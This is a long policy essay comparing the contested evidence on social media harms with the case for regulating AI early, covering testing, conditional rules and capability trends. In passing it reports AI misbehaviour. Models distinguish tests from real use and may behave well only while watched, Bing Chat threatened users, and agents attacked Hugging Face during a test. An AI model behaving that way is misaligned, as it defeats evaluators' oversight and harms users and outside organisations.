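*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same experiment, staying off the platforms had little or no effect on people's political views, dislike of opposing parties or beliefs about election fraud.

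Other researchers in the same collaboration with Meta changed what people saw instead of removing them from the platform. Their experiments lasted three months and each had more than 20,000 participants. One showed posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm, one removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and one reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms but saw more political and untrustworthy content, and people without reshared posts learned less news. None of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

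These results are good evidence that switching off the algorithm would not quickly reduce polarisation. They are much weaker evidence that social media never contributed to it, because participants had used the platforms for years and their friends' feeds stayed the same. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also showed that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison group was not using the usual one.

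A later experiment on X did find an effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension, which did not require X's permission, to show people more or fewer posts expressing hostility towards political opponents. Over ten days, this changed participants' feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The posts a feed promotes can therefore affect political hostility, at least slightly and for a short time.

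### Haidt and his critics

The dispute over teenagers is more heated. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media replaced a childhood based on play between about 2010 and 2015 and caused a wave of anxiety and depression. His case relies heavily on timing. Teenagers' mental health worsened in several countries at about the time they got smartphones, and most among girls, who used social media more.

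Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and wrote that science did not support its main claim. In her view, researchers looking for large effects had mostly found no association or a small one, and young people with existing problems may use social media more or use it differently. She also thought alarm about social media could distract from other causes, such as poverty and violence. Years earlier, in a remark quoted by NetFamilyNews, she had told a journalist that the real threat was a "campaign of misinformation" aimed at parents and teachers.

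Haidt replied that averages over all teenagers and all kinds of screen use hide the harm to girls who use social media heavily. He also argued that experiments on individuals cannot detect a change in how a whole generation spends its time. He said the critics had no other explanation that fitted the timing in several countries.

The two sides also disagree about what the experiments show. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that it combined studies of one-day breaks from social media, when people may feel withdrawal, with studies of breaks lasting several weeks, when they might feel the benefit.

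Timing is weak evidence for either position. Thinkable Review's *The Kids Are All Right Online*, an opinion essay critical of Haidt, claims that self-reported distress among young Australians has fallen sharply since 2022 even though they still use social media heavily. This fits poorly with a simple version of his theory, but distress can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to phones.

Much of the disagreement is about how large the effects on groups are. Allcott and colleagues mention that an index of young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Their estimate for Instagram is about a ninth of that, and the estimate from Facebook's arrival at colleges is about a quarter. These comparisons are rough because the measures and age groups differ, but they suggest that social media could have caused most of the decline only if years of use, several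 platforms together or changes in whole peer groups did much more damage than researchers have measured so far.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the evidence in December 2023 in *Social Media and Adolescent Health*. They concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the level of the whole population. They described potential harms and benefits that depend on the child and on what the child does online, and recommended better design standards and more access to data for researchers. The review covered only evidence available in 2023, so it did not include the larger deactivation experiment or the latest results from Melbourne.

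### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

In the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the Australian regulator compared the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 from before the law took effect with their answers about three months later:

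| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Child says most children of the same age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but use hardly changed. Some of this use is lawful because the ban covers only accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in. Half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. About 18 percent said the platform had wrongly estimated their age, and 37 percent had listed themselves as 16 or over. Children also used messaging services and online games more often than before.

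*Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study in the BMJ, had similar results. It followed up 408 adolescents after three months. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Two-thirds of these users had encountered an age check, but the most common kind only required them to state their age.

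To isolate the law's effect, the researchers compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be very similar apart from the law, so a sudden difference at the 16th birthday would be evidence of its effect. They estimated a difference in daily use of about 5 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 92-point decrease to an 83-point increase, which includes almost every possible result. The estimate used only 49 teenagers below the cut-off and 38 above it, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a drop of 45 points. The method would also miss some effects on friends, for example if 16-year-olds used Snapchat less because their 15-year-old friends had left.

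The simpler before-and-after figures are consistent with a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over. But the groups were small, and the researchers did not treat this as proof that the law had worked.

The ban can improve children's health only if platforms check ages and close accounts, children then use social media less, and using it less does them good. The evidence so far shows a failure at the first step. Headlines about a failed ban do not distinguish this from a failure of reduced use to help children. Neither survey can show whether children are better off without social media, because so few of them are without it. Suppose the 4.4 percent of children who account for the fall in overall use each gained 0.1 standard deviations in well-being. The average gain among all children would be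 only 0.0044 standard deviations, far too small for a survey of 803 children to detect. The eSafety Commissioner accordingly wrote that it was too early to judge the intended benefits. About two-thirds of the children said the law had not affected them.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. But this is a poor measure of how many children have left, since one child can have several accounts. In CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*, Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said some companies were not complying fully because they wanted the law to fail. Meta said it was complying and that blanket bans push teenagers towards unregulated parts of the internet.

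The Conversation's *85% of kids evade social media bans in Australia* (2026) argues that the ban should be judged over a generation, like laws that gradually end tobacco sales. Habits among friends may change slowly, and the fall in the share of children who think everyone uses social media could be an early sign of this change. But a policy is hard to correct if nobody may judge it for twenty years. The regulator plans further surveys 12 and 24 months after the ban began. Nearly a year into the ban, a report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?* (정 and 신, 2026), still relied on the two three-month studies.

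### Which harms are well supported

Some of the most serious harms can be established without a population study. CBS describes the case of Mac Holdsworth, an Australian teenager. A man in his forties tricked him into sending an intimate photo over social media, demanded money, and then sent the photo to Mac's family and friends. Mac took his own life the following year. In cases of extortion, grooming or incitement, investigators can often reconstruct what happened from messages. Such records establish that people use platforms to do severe harm, but not how much of that harm a different platform design would have prevented.

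Court results are a different kind of evidence from studies. A 2026 verdict held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to young users, and both have appealed. Other companies have settled their cases without admitting wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*. A jury decides whether a company is legally responsible for a particular injury, not how large the average effect on teenagers is, and a company may settle simply because a trial would be expensive or embarrassing.

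Randomised experiments have found that Facebook slightly worsens adults' mood on average, which makes this the best supported of the diffuse harms. The evidence of harm to teenagers is observational, and it is strongest for heavy users in early adolescence, particularly girls. It is still only a plausible hypothesis that social media caused most of the decline in young people's mental health. The evidence that ordinary feeds make people more politically hostile over a few months is even weaker, although the experiment on X shows that some changes to a feed can have an effect.

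The first premise is therefore true in the sense that social media contributed to serious harm for some people. The stronger claim, that platforms damaged the mental health of a generation, is much less certain. Anyone who uses it to argue for AI rules is relying on something researchers have not settled after two decades of social media.

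## Whether to regulate AI before harm is proven

Both sides of the AI debate cite the unsettled evidence on social media. People who want early rules say governments waited more than a decade for proof and still don't have it, while a generation of children grew up on the platforms. Their opponents say a law passed in 2010 would have been based on a guess, given how much researchers still disagree about the harm.

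### The case against acting early

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, briefly states the opponents' view in *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (January 2025). Its main objection is that people have never agreed on what better social media would look like. Some want platforms to remove more controversial posts, and others want them to remove fewer. Without targeted advertising, users would have more privacy but might have to pay for a subscription. A ban on children might protect some of them while cutting others off from friends and communities.

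People who share a goal may disagree about how to reach it. Congress has tried for years to pass a national privacy law, but its members cannot agree on whether individuals may sue, whether federal law should override state laws, or whether companies must ask for consent before they use data. Rules can also backfire. ITIF mentions that regulation against online sex trafficking can endanger sex workers, and it expects that greater liability would make platforms censor more. It also argues that nobody could have predicted today's social media 20 years ago and that nobody can predict AI 20 years ahead. Premature rules could therefore greatly harm the United States by weakening it in economic competition with China and depriving it of benefits in education and healthcare. ITIF recommends that the government identify specific harms that markets handle badly and regulate those.

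The objection about goals is weaker for frontier AI. People who argue over which posts Facebook should remove can still agree that nobody should release a pandemic virus or shut down a hospital's computers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence involving more than 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated safety policies in 2025. Most such policies cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act by themselves. But this agreement doesn't extend to how much risk is acceptable or what to give up to reduce it. People hardly agree more about consumer chatbots than they did about social media. Adults disagree, for example, about whether a chatbot should play a romantic partner or which of its political answers are biased.

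Unintended effects are just as likely with AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that monitoring that bans users who ask about dangerous subjects can also obstruct safety researchers. Legislators who act early might also regulate the wrong thing. In 2023, a legislator could reasonably have decided which models to regulate by how much compute developers used to train them. By 2025, more of the improvement in models came from refining them after initial training and from letting them calculate for longer before they answered.

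Nobody can forecast AI in 2045, as ITIF says, but a rule about a model that a company wants to release next month requires knowledge only of that model. Uncertainty also undermines ITIF's position, because someone who cannot predict the effects of AI cannot know that waiting is safe or that early rules would be very expensive. ITIF also thinks Congress should have passed a privacy law years ago, so it accepts that at least one earlier rule would have been an improvement.

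ITIF also credits platforms with learning from their mistakes, for instance in content moderation and children's safety. That is a good argument for waiting to regulate only when a company can correct its mistakes.

### The value of waiting when harm is irreversible

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower the net benefits of an activity, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict it somewhat. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley to build a dam. If it waits, it can still build the dam after learning how much the valley is worth, but if it floods the valley first, it will learn this too late to preserve it. Leaving the valley alone therefore has the extra value of letting the government act on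 what it learns.

A government that waits to regulate AI can still decide against a rule, but it may lose the chance to prevent the harm, so it is unclear which choice keeps more options open. Suppose, for illustration, that a harm has a 5 percent chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 1,000, and that a rule costing 10 would prevent it completely if adopted now. A government that adopts the rule now pays 10 whether or not the harm would have occurred. A government that waits pays nothing in the 95 percent of cases where the harm never occurs. In the other 5 percent, it adopts the rule late, pays the 10, and suffers whatever part of the loss it can no longer avoid.

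Suppose a rule costs 10 and, if adopted now, would prevent a loss of 1,000 that has a 5 percent chance of occurring. If a rule adopted only after harm appears can still avoid 90 percent of the loss, waiting costs 0.05 × (10 + 100) = 5.5 on average, so waiting is better than acting now, which costs 10. If the late rule can avoid only 10 percent, waiting costs 0.05 × (10 + 900) = 45.5 on average, and acting now is much better. The two choices cost the same when a late rule would avoid 81 percent of the loss.

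The 5 percent is the figure that people dispute most. This table gives the average cost of waiting for three different probabilities, to compare with the cost of 10 for acting now:

| Chance of the harm | Late rule avoids 90% of the loss | Late rule avoids 50% | Late rule avoids 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 25.5 | 45.5 |
| 20% | 22 | 102 | 182 |

Someone who puts the chance of harm at 1 percent would wait in every case, and someone who puts it at 20 percent would never wait. Neither can check their estimate against a record of past AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call estimating the probability of such risks "not meaningful". But a government still has to choose whether to wait, even if it refuses to estimate the probability. If a late rule would avoid only 10 percent of the loss, waiting makes sense only if the government thinks the chance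 of harm is below about 1.1 percent.

Many harms from consumer chatbots belong towards the left of the table. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour for all its users in a day, although this doesn't undo the harm to a child who has already been hurt. An engineered pandemic belongs on the right. The release of an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities also belongs there, because nobody can recall the copies. Other harms from frontier AI are easier to repair. Hugging Face, for example, survived the attack by OpenAI's agents.

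Rules can be hard to reverse too. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that environmental policies involve sunk costs and political inflexibility, which favour doing less than one otherwise would. This effect is often larger than the opposite effect of irreversible damage, which favours doing more. An AI rule could become similarly entrenched once companies have hired compliance staff and the largest developers have discovered that it keeps out smaller rivals.

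Legislators can lower the average cost of acting early by making the rule easier to undo. Suppose that 2 of the rule's cost of 10 falls before anyone knows whether the danger is real, and that the rule expires if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the chance that the danger is real is 5 percent, the average cost of acting early falls to 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.4. This is less than the average cost of waiting, even when a late rule would avoid 90 percent of the loss. An expiry date can therefore matter as much as the rule's content, provided that legislators let the rule expire.

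All these calculations assume that waiting will eventually show whether a technology is harmful. Two decades of waiting did not settle that question for social media, and the first months of Australia's ban have not settled it yet.

### The evidence dilemma and evidence-based policy

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, with more emphasis on the quality of the evidence. The evidence is solid for harm from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists mostly of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical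 arguments. The previous edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could even make it impossible to reduce a risk after the evidence had arrived.

In 2024, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in an essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that would be expensive or hard to undo. They also called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, used similar language that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models.

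In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell objected that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and many of them have received money from these companies. A record without accidents also proves little about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

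Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show who is right about AI. Tobacco companies were wrong because smoking causes cancer, and someone who demanded the same evidence about a harmless product could have been right.

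More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025 and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

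The objection that these measures would burden developers has some force, particularly for small companies. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, and that a wrongly included company would mostly face extra paperwork. They also address the worry that reporting rules lead to stricter ones, arguing that if this happens, it will be because the information convinced legislators.

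The two camps agree on more than the argument over tobacco suggests. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to speed up evidence gathering through tests before release, more disclosure, monitoring after release, and legal protection for researchers who probe a model's safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) built on the evidence dilemma in its advice to the state. California has since adopted SB 53, which requires developers to be transparent about their safety policies and to report incidents. These requirements are process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense. The two camps still disagree about how much evidence a government should need before it tells a company not to release a model.

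### Testing a model before its release

Governments have an advantage with AI that they lacked with social media, because much more can be tested before release. Facebook's effects depended on who joined, what they posted and how millions of people treated one another over several years, so there was very little to test before it opened. An AI model has most of its skills before the public uses it, so a developer can ask it hundreds of questions about virology, let it attack a practice network, or pay experts to try to get round its safeguards.

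This applies less to consumer chatbots. A test can show whether a chatbot will discuss suicide methods with a child, but not whether a lonely user will depend on it after a year. Such effects emerge with use, as they did on social media, so regulators will have to look for them after release.

Even for dangerous capabilities, tests can overstate or understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in practice. Models often do better on tests than on real work, which exaggerates the danger. But models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well only while researchers are watching. Testers may also miss a skill that a determined attacker would find later. A test can also cause harm itself, as the Hugging Face attack demonstrated.

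How accurate a test must be depends on what happens if it fails. In the earlier example, suppose a test costs 1 and always reveals in advance whether the harm is coming. The government would adopt the rule only when it was needed, at an average total cost of 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, far below the cost of either adopting the rule without testing or waiting. But suppose the test misses one dangerous case in five, and a late rule would avoid only 10 percent of the loss. The average cost rises to 10.5, slightly more than adopting the rule straight away. Tests that are accurate enough for recoverable harms may therefore be too weak for catastrophic ones.

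### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. The randomised trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to work through tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Because the comparison group had the internet, the trial directly measured marginal risk.

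The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but this difference could have been due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI became less impressed with it over the weeks.

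These results are good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in two months. They also show that a model's high score on a written biology test is a poor predictor of what a beginner can do with that model in a laboratory.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the much lower rate they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6 to about 12 percent. When they combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or more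 than doubled it. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps.

The trial's design leaves other questions open. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, so the trial was easier than real weapons work. But a serious attacker might have some training, more time than the trial's eight weeks and better skill at using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had moved on to newer models. The trial therefore provides little evidence about Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged to have reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

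### Rules that wait for a test result

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if a test turns out badly. Developers' safety policies already contain such promises, known as if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction, the developer must add stronger security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed such a threshold.

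Conditional rules are attractive because people can agree on them while disagreeing about the probability of harm. Suppose a rule would cost 10 units and takes effect only if a perfect test finds the danger. Someone who thinks the chance of danger is 1 percent expects the rule to cost 0.1, and someone who thinks it is 20 percent expects it to cost 2, plus the cost of testing in each case. Both may find this acceptable, even though they would disagree about whether to adopt the rule today. A conditional rule also partly answers ITIF's demand that governments identify a specific harm first, since it describes the harm and imposes no restriction until there is evidence of the danger.

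Writing the condition is harder. Most developers' policies lack numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and "meaningfully help" is vague. Suppose a law set the limit at a doubling of beginners' success. The biology trial's estimate was 1.4 times, with a range that includes both no effect and a doubling. On that evidence, a law that restricted models only after somebody proved they crossed the limit would allow these models, while a law that restricted every model whose developer could not show it was below the limit would restrict them. A conditional rule must therefore also specify who bears the burden of proof. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 included both kinds of policy, some requiring extra safeguards when new evidence of risk appeared and others requiring evidence of safety before release.

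The earlier arithmetic suggests putting the burden of proof on the developer where a missed danger would be catastrophic and irreversible, and on the regulator where a later correction would undo most of the damage. The speed of the test also matters. The biology trial took eight weeks to run and almost six months more to publish, so a rule that depends on such a trial must either delay releases or rely on quicker, less realistic tests in the meantime. Open-weight models have to be tested before release, because a later restriction would affect only people who chose to obey it.

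Conditional rules would have been less useful for social media, because no quick test could have triggered them. A 2010 law could have imposed restrictions if Facebook was shown to harm teenagers, but researchers would still be arguing about whether that condition had been met. The same kind of dispute could delay chatbot rules that depend on proof that chatbots cause loneliness or dependence. For those harms, a more workable trigger would be something a regulator can count, such as reported incidents or a company's failures to follow its own safety procedures.

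## Speed of change in platforms and in AI models

The definitions in a law have to fit the technology that exists when the law takes effect, which may be years after somebody drafts it. How fast a product's abilities change, how fast people adopt it and how fast governments make law are separate questions. A product can spread quickly while hardly changing, and an AI model can become much more capable before it has any customers. The usual argument, that governments were too slow for social media and AI moves even faster, combines all three speeds.

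### How platforms changed

Early Facebook was a collection of profile pages that users had to visit one by one. In September 2006, it introduced News Feed, which gathered friends' activity on one page. The like button followed in February 2009 and gave the company a record of what pleased each user. Later that year, Facebook began to show popular posts first by default, and Twitter added a retweet button. Twitter and Instagram adopted ranked feeds in 2016.

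TikTok, which absorbed the app Musical.ly in August 2018, made it almost unnecessary for users to have friends on the platform. It recommends short videos from strangers and uses the time a person spends watching each one to choose the next. Instagram copied the format in August 2020, and YouTube released its own version worldwide in July 2021.

Social media platforms went through a handful of large changes in 15 years. Each could alter a platform's effects, so both research and law became outdated. For example, the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges describes a site without a feed. But legislators had years between changes, and most of the changes were design choices that a company could reverse.

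### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays specialists to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

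METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its estimates using more tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but later corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to about a quarter. Other recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated three years later, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, at least 270 times as long.

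METR cannot say how far above 16 hours the figure is, because its collection had too few long tasks to measure reliably beyond that point. The earlier part of the increase is also open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The easier range, below 30 minutes, accounts for a factor of almost nine in the 270-fold increase.

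The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human task times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than the value for any one model. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but this remains untested.

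*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

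### The Epoch Capabilities Index and changes of leader

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. More recently, the best score has risen about 14 points a year. Among the models METR has measured, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling roughly every 4.3 months. The conversion comes from METR's own data, so this estimate is more a consistency check than independent confirmation.

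*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same improvement in ability. A small rise in either measure can therefore reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because software can check answers automatically.

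The leading model changes every few weeks or months. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index in early September 2026, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led by the end of the month. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reported that Fable 5.2 was ahead at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals one setting lower. A rule that named particular models would need frequent revision, but the same two companies were at the top throughout.

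### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps researchers build better AI, past trends could underestimate future progress. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, though with considerable uncertainty.

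The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different analyses of the tests and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* finds the acceleration alarming but concedes that it is hard to see in public models alone. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

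Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar metric. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's version of the Epoch index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher, far less than double.

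In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) rejects the charts as a guide to real work. Using the companies' data, he estimates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are more than 30 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time taken by specialists new to the project, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it. Naam also points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

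Yet the real-world data show rapid improvement at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But the tasks may have differed, because researchers could change what they delegated as the models improved.

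The evidence for rapid progress is therefore much stronger than the evidence for runaway acceleration. Rapid progress alone gives governments reason to worry about how long they take to make laws.

### What can happen in 38 months

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act on 15 December 2020, and the law applied in full from 17 February 2024. This took about 38 months. An ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 38/*d* in that time:

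| Doubling time | Doublings in 38 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.4 | About 43-fold |
| 4 months | 9.5 | About 720-fold |
| 89 days | 13 | About 8,000-fold |

The projection depends heavily on which trend is used, and none of the trends has to continue. Money, chips or useful training data could run short, and developers can hold back models, as some did in 2026. But even the slowest trend in the table would lengthen a one-hour horizon to 43 hours, so legislators would be writing rules for models that nobody had tested.

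Most of the delay in regulating social media in Europe came before the legislative procedure began. More than 14 years passed between the launch of Facebook's News Feed and the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, and just over three more passed before the Act fully applied. Europe could have had most of the same law a decade sooner by proposing it earlier, without speeding up the procedure. Starting early helps less with AI, because three years is a long time in AI development.

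### Why longer tasks do not mean equally more harm

A 720-fold longer time horizon would not make a model 720 times as dangerous. The horizon measures performance on tidy tasks with clear criteria for success, mostly in software. Real attacks often depend on access, materials and a victim's mistakes, and better models also help defenders. The biology trial showed that a model's test scores can be a poor guide to what a beginner achieves with it.

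Harm can also rise in steps. If an attack has ten necessary stages and a model can do only nine, getting better at those nine may add very little, but learning the tenth could make the whole attack possible. The curve on METR's chart could therefore rise smoothly for years without serious harm, and then harm could increase suddenly.

A hospital cannot use an agent that fails half the time, but an attacker who loses nothing by failing can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts are not fully independent. METR found that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying helps only with the rest.

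### How fast people and companies adopt AI

Facebook launched in February 2004 and reported 800 million monthly users in September 2011, about seven and a half years later. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years later. Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use, so the comparison, if anything, understates how much faster ChatGPT grew.

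ChatGPT had an easier start, though. When Facebook reached 800 million users, just over 2 billion people were online, so more than a third of them used it. In 2025, about 6 billion people were online, and ChatGPT's 800 million users were around 13 percent of them. Facebook was also open only to students at first and was of little use to people whose friends had not joined, whereas a chatbot is useful even if nobody else uses it.

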